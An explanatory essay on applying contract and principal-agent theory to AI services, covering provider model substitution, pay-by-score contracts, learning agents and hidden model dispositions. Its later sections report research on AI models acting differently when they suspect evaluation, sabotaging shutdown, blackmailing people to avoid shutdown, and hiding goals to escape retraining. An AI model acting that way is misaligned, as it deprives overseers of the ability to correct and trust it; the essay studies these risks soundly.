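A hospital that hires a firm to summarise medical notes usually pays per token (a word or piece of a word). The hospital can't see which model wrote a summary, so the firm can raise its profit by using a cheaper model, and the hospital may attribute a poor summary to chance. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) adds that payment per token rewards wordy answers, while a flat subscription rewards the provider for accepting lower quality.

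*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cai and colleagues tested a range of auditing methods in 2025 and concluded that a swap by the firm is hard to detect from the responses alone.

*Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) proposes paying by results instead. An automated evaluator, such as a set of unit tests or another language model, scores each response, and the payment depends on the score. The client knows from past data how often each of the firm's models earns each score. The client doesn't know what the models cost to run, except that the best one costs at most b more than the cheapest. The contract must lead the firm to use the best model for any costs within that limit.

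The firm's type is its costs, but this approach doesn't require a list of possible types or their probabilities. The contract guards against the worst case, in which every cheaper model saves the firm the full b.

Suppose the client pays B if a response passes some test and nothing if it fails. Let TP be the chance that the best model passes (the true positive rate) and FP the highest chance that any cheaper model passes (the false positive rate). Using the best model then raises the firm's expected payment by at least B × (TP − FP), which must cover b. With FN = 1 − TP for the chance that the best model fails, the smallest sufficient payment is

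B = b/(TP − FP) = b/(1 − (FP + FN)).

A client therefore minimizes its largest payment by using the test with the smallest sum of error rates, a standard criterion in statistics. The expected payment is B × TP, or b/(1 − FP/TP), so the test with the smallest ratio FP/TP minimizes it. The 2024 paper proves that no other contract that works for all costs within the limit can lower either the largest payment or the expected payment further. The best test may award part of the payment for some scores.

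For example, suppose the best model's code passes 80% of the time, and two cheaper models' code passes 60% and 50%. If using a cheaper model might save the firm up to 1 cent per task, the client must pay 1/(0.8 − 0.6) = 5 cents for each pass. If the client knew that the 60% model saved only half a cent and the 50% model saved 1 cent, about 3.3 cents would be enough. The required payment grows without limit as the models' pass rates get closer together.

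Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen calculated such contracts for the Llama 2 family of open models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and estimated running costs from electricity use. Not knowing the costs raised the payment for a pass by 14.9% on entry-level programming problems and by 14.7% on a harder set. The contract for the easier problems was more expensive because the largest model had a smaller lead on them.

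For conversation, GPT-4 scored answers to 80 prompts on a scale from 1 to 10. The table gives the best contracts among those whose payments never fall as the score rises. Payments are in dollars per million tokens.

| What the client minimises | Average payment, costs known | Average payment, costs hidden | Largest payment, costs known | Largest payment, costs hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average payment | 4.19 | 4.82 | 10.6 | 12.2 |
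| Largest payment | 4.73 | 5.48 | 6.16 | 6.63 |

Hidden costs raise the lowest possible average payment by 15% and the lowest possible maximum by 7.6%. (The paper gives the second figure as 1.7%, which doesn't match its own data.) The contract with the lowest average pays only for the highest scores, which a cautious firm may dislike. The one with the lowest maximum pays nothing for the worst scores, a basic amount for middling ones and extra for the best. These figures come from three old models of similar design, so they are weak evidence of what such contracts would cost in today's market.

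A client that can assign probabilities to the firm's costs may do better on average than with a worst-case contract, which has to work for all the possible costs. If the costs are all multiples of one unknown number, such as the price of electricity, the client faces the problem with cost types that Alon and colleagues studied. It might then gain by giving up on the firms with the highest costs.

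### When evaluation costs money and clients can leave

The cost of checking work can cancel the entire gain from having it done. Suppose a task costs the provider 1 and is worth 2 to the client, but the client can verify the result only by spending 1. The client then pays 1 for the work and 1 for the check, which leaves no gain. Without the check, the provider would have no reason to do the work.

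The adaptive contracts of 2026 reduce this expense by using a free, rough signal to decide when to pay for a proper evaluation. In one experiment, the provider could run GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini or GPT-4o. The rough signal was whether an answer exceeded 250 characters. For the proper evaluation, a person compared the answer with a reference answer. The researchers assumed that an answer that won the comparison was worth $2. Under the best contract, the client sends only short answers to a person and pays $0.47 for each one that wins and $0.03 for each long answer. The client earns $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the closest contract that doesn't adapt.

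Clients of AI services can also usually leave at any time. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that this undermines two common kinds of contract. If the client pays for each success but leaves after the first one, the provider receives a single payment however long it takes, so it uses whichever model reaches a success most cheaply. On a benchmark of software tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50% of the time, but Opus cost 3.36 times as much to run, or about 2.75 times as much per success. If the client instead pays only for an unbroken run of successes and leaves after the first failure, the provider is never paid and again prefers the cheaper model.

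Velasevic and colleagues find the contract with the smallest maximum payment among those that work for every permitted leaving rule. It pays a fixed amount if the record of successes and failures is at least as likely under the promised model as under the cheap one. For the two Claude models, it pays if about 56% or more of the tasks have succeeded when the client leaves. The amount is again a cost saving divided by a measure of how much the two models' records differ, this time for the least favourable leaving rule. In this setting, the provider's type is known and only its action is hidden.

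A provider may also secretly choose how long a model works. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* studies this with linear contracts. A model that spends x tokens reaches an accuracy of

M(1 − e^(−kx)),

where M is the ceiling and k determines how quickly the model approaches it. If c is the cost of a token relative to the value of a percentage point of accuracy, the model becomes worth using once the provider's share α exceeds τ = c/(Mk). The provider then aims for an accuracy of M(1 − τ/α). If this were the only model, the client's best share would be √τ.

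Suppose a weak model has M = 60 and τ = 0.04, and a strong one has M = 90 and τ = 0.09. If the provider had only the strong model, the client would offer a share of 0.3 and keep the equivalent of 44.1 percentage points. But when both models are available, the provider earns more at that share by running the weak one, and it switches to the strong one only at a share of about 0.416. The client's best choice is to offer that share and keep 41.2, since offering 0.2 and accepting the weak model would leave it with 38.4. In tests with six pairs of open models, clients and providers that both learned by trial and error settled on contracts close to the predicted ones.

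### Algorithms that learn from payments

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm tries actions and gradually favours those that bring more reward. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) adds a second algorithm, the principal, which influences the first, the agent, by paying it. At each step the principal sees the current situation and offers a contract. The agent then takes a hidden action, and the outcome determines both the payment and the next situation.

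Ivanov and colleagues hold the principal's contracts fixed and find the agent's best responses, then hold those responses fixed and find better contracts. They prove that repeating this reaches an equilibrium in which neither side would want to change its plan in any situation. For a task of 50 steps, it takes at most 51 rounds. The proof requires full knowledge of the environment, and the agent in the theorem has no hidden type.

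They also tested a version that learns from experience on the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect coins on a grid. A coin of an agent's own colour is worth five times as much to it as one of the other colour, so the pair does best if each collects only its own colour. A principal that learned when to pay achieved much higher welfare than a hand-written payment rule with the same total subsidy.

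Learning algorithms don't always respond to contracts as a rational agent would. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* considers an agent that favours whichever action would have earned it the most in total so far. The agent can idle, work at a cost of 1/6 and succeed half the time, or work harder at a cost of 1/2 and always succeed. Success is worth 1 to the principal, who earns 1/3 per round under the best fixed contract. The principal can earn about 5/12 per round by paying slightly more than 2/3 for success in the first half of the rounds and nothing afterwards. The agent works harder while it is paid, then switches to the 1/6-cost action and keeps working unpaid because that action's total payoff is still higher than that of idling.

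At the halfway point, hard work and ordinary work have the same positive total payoff for the agent. Once payments stop, the total for hard work falls by 1/2 per round and the total for ordinary work by only 1/6, so the agent switches to ordinary work and continues it unpaid until the end. The principal averages 5/12 per round, a quarter more than before, and the agent's gains fall to about zero. A more sophisticated learning rule protects the agent from this, as does uncertainty about when the relationship will end.

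*Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) studies agents with hidden types. Two agents differ in a private skill that multiplies the value of what they collect. The principal offers both the same share and never asks for their types. The paper compares a greedy principal, which maximises its own earnings, with one that also tries to reduce inequality among the three parties, and with a fixed share of two thirds. Equality in the table is 1 minus the Gini index, so 1 means equal wealth. Gather-Trade-Build is a more complex game of trading and house-building.

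| | Coin Game: total wealth | Coin Game: equality | Coin Game: poorest party | Gather-Trade-Build: total wealth | Gather-Trade-Build: equality | Gather-Trade-Build: poorest party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy principal | 3.4 | 0.20 | −0.2 | 134.5 | 0.85 | 17.7 |
| Fixed share of 2/3 | 45.5 | 0.95 | 11.2 | 180.7 | 0.92 | 38.3 |
| Principal that dislikes inequality | 45.5 | 0.99 | 14.7 | 306.4 | 0.91 | 75.5 |

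The greedy principal in the Coin Game earned less than 4, while under the fixed share every party, including the principal, earned at least 11. Tłuczek and colleagues had made the principal learn more slowly than the agents so that it wouldn't cut the share to nothing before the agents learned to refuse, but this was not enough.

The large gain in Gather-Trade-Build is uncertain, because it appeared at only one of the three weights on inequality tested and the training runs varied widely. At the other two weights, total wealth was 152 and 174, both below the total under the fixed share.

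*Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's mistaken beliefs as its hidden characteristic. A principal can profit from such mistakes. If the agent must spend 1 to do the work and thinks an outcome has a 50% chance when the true chance is 25%, it will work for a promise of 2 if that outcome occurs, but the principal pays only 0.5 on average.

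In their simulations, the principal starts with 300 candidate models of the agent's beliefs. After each episode, it raises the probability of the models that predicted the agent's choices and uses the updated probabilities to design the next contract. With three decisions per episode, it consistently identified the right model within 200 episodes. With one decision, it sometimes failed because the agent rarely or never reached some situations. When the researchers left the true model out of the candidates, the principal never settled on one, although the candidates included a close match. The principal also sees the agent's actions and knows their costs, which makes its task easier than in most contract problems.

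### Models with dispositions of their own

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) considers a supervising model that delegates subtasks to other models. Rauba and colleagues argue that principal-agent theory applies whenever the supervisor lacks information that the others have and their goals conflict. The supervisor doesn't see everything in another model's context, can't read that model's goals from its billions of parameters, and may get an explanation that differs from the reasoning behind a decision. As evidence of conflicting goals, they cite experiments in which models misbehaved after learning that they faced replacement. They recommend better monitoring for hidden actions and stronger screening to distinguish superficial from robust alignment.

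Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, accept part of this view. Developers build AI agents to optimise, as economists assume people do, but nobody can be sure what an agent is optimising. A developer can't specify in advance everything it wants to reward, much as the parties to a contract can't foresee every contingency. But Hadfield and Koh reject simply relabelling the people in economic models as AI. Unlike most people, an AI agent has no inherent dislike of work, and its designer may be able to prevent shirking by choosing its reward function, which would make contracts and monitoring unnecessary.

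In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) uses principal-agent theory to describe the problems with AI agents, but warns that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Kolt argues for new technical and legal infrastructure to make AI agents visible and to establish who is liable for them.

The case for treating a deployed model as a typed agent rests on analogy. In contract theory, screening means that agents sort themselves by choosing from a menu. Tests for bad dispositions in a model are closer to a medical examination, and the theorems about menus do not show how well such tests work. Those theorems apply directly to firms if a client can list the possible costs and their probabilities. Learning algorithms fall in between, because the convergence theorem does not cover hidden types, and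 neither paper with hidden types proves that its learning method converges. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* lists a learner with a hidden type as an open problem.

### Does the system value payment?

Contract theory assumes that an agent maximises its payment P minus its cost c. An AI model that cares less about money can still fit this assumption. If it values each unit of payment at v, it maximises vP − c, which leads to the same choices as maximising P − c/v. Caring half as much about payment is therefore equivalent to having twice the costs, so the theory of cost types covers such a model.

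No contract can influence an AI system that is indifferent to payment. Such a system is also indifferent between the contracts on a menu, so the principal can't use payments to make its choice reveal its type. In the standard model, this agent would do no work. A deployed system with its own goals might do damage instead. The approximation guarantees for linear contracts don't cover that case, because they assume that no outcome is worth less than zero to the principal.

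The evidence on what models value is mixed. Hadfield and Koh cite one 2025 study in which language models behaved as if they had consistent preferences, and another that disputes whether those preferences are stable. Models can play the part of an economic agent. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Kirshner and colleagues in which models played both employer and worker. They favoured enforceable incentive contracts over trust, and more deliberation brought their behaviour closer to the theoretical prediction. But as Hadfield and Koh note, language models have been trained on economics textbooks, so they may reproduce the behaviour of a paid worker without valuing pay.

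Legal liability avoids this difficulty if it falls on the companies that build or deploy a model, since companies do respond to money.

### Is the list of types known?

Even if a client knows which models an AI provider could run, a contract designed to deter the provider from using one of them may not deter it from using the others. Velasevic and colleagues designed a contract to make a provider use Claude Sonnet 4.5 rather than Sonnet 3.7, and found that it also deterred the use of every other Claude model on the leaderboard they used. But in calculations with invented models, such a contract could fail to deter the use of a model that was less accurate and more expensive than the one it was designed to deter.

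Nobody has a complete list of the dispositions a deployed model might have. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which a model trained to write insecure code began recommending an assassin to a user with marital troubles. A list of types drawn up before the experiment would probably not have included that one. Carroll's robust approach doesn't require a full list of the agent's actions, but it assumes that the agent wants to be paid.

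Another problem is that all copies of a model have the same type. A platform that hires 1,000 freelancers draws 1,000 types, so a few bad ones hardly affect its average profit. A company that runs 1,000 copies of one model draws only one type, so a bad draw affects every copy. Most of the theory maximises expected profit, which is a poor guide to the risk in this case.

### Do tests predict behaviour in use?

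The principal must know each type's outcome probabilities, and for AI systems it usually estimates them from tests. If test results differ from performance on real tasks, the contract can fail even if nobody manipulated the tests. In the coding example, the client paid 5 cents for a pass because the models passed 80% and 60% of the time in tests. If the best model passes only 70% of real tasks, using it instead of the 60% model earns the firm an extra half a cent but may cost it an extra 1 cent, so the firm switches to the cheaper model. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen acknowledge that benchmarks don't reflect the variety of real requests.

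A model that can recognise a test creates a harder problem, because it may act differently when it thinks nobody is evaluating it. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result. But if a model can adjust its behaviour when it suspects a test, the result is something like the agent's own report of its type, which a principal can trust only if the agent has nothing to gain by misreporting.

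Basing pay on scores for real work helps, provided the agent can't tell which requests the principal will check. Otherwise, a firm could send only those requests to its best model.

### Can the principal commit?

A client and a provider can sign an enforceable contract, but some promises are difficult to verify. If the client inspects half as often and doubles the payments that follow an inspection, the provider's incentives stay the same and the cost of inspection halves. The client can repeat this indefinitely, so no best contract exists, as with lotteries over contracts. The 2026 paper on adaptive contracts shows that a best contract does exist if the client can't commit to how often it inspects, or if an inspection can only reduce the payment.

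With learning algorithms, the designer can program the principal to keep its promises, but Ivanov and colleagues look for an equilibrium in which it makes no binding promises about later steps. In their small two-step example, this reduces the principal's earnings. In each step, the agent can take an action that costs 0.8 and succeeds 90% of the time, or a free one that succeeds 10% of the time. Each success is worth 14/9 to the principal. Without commitment, the principal pays 1 for each success and earns 1 in total. If it could commit to offering nothing in the second step after a failure in the first, it could pay 0.9 for a success in the first step and would earn about 1.06 in total.

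A developer has far more power over a model than an employer has over a worker, because the developer can retrain the model after learning its type. Hadfield and Koh ask whether AI agents will let people change the agents' preferences, and point to tests in 2025 in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism and Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. If a model prefers to keep a goal and would lose it by revealing it, the model has an incentive to hide it. A menu of contracts can elicit the truth only if the principal promises not to use the answer against the agent, which for a dangerous goal would mean promising to leave the goal in place.
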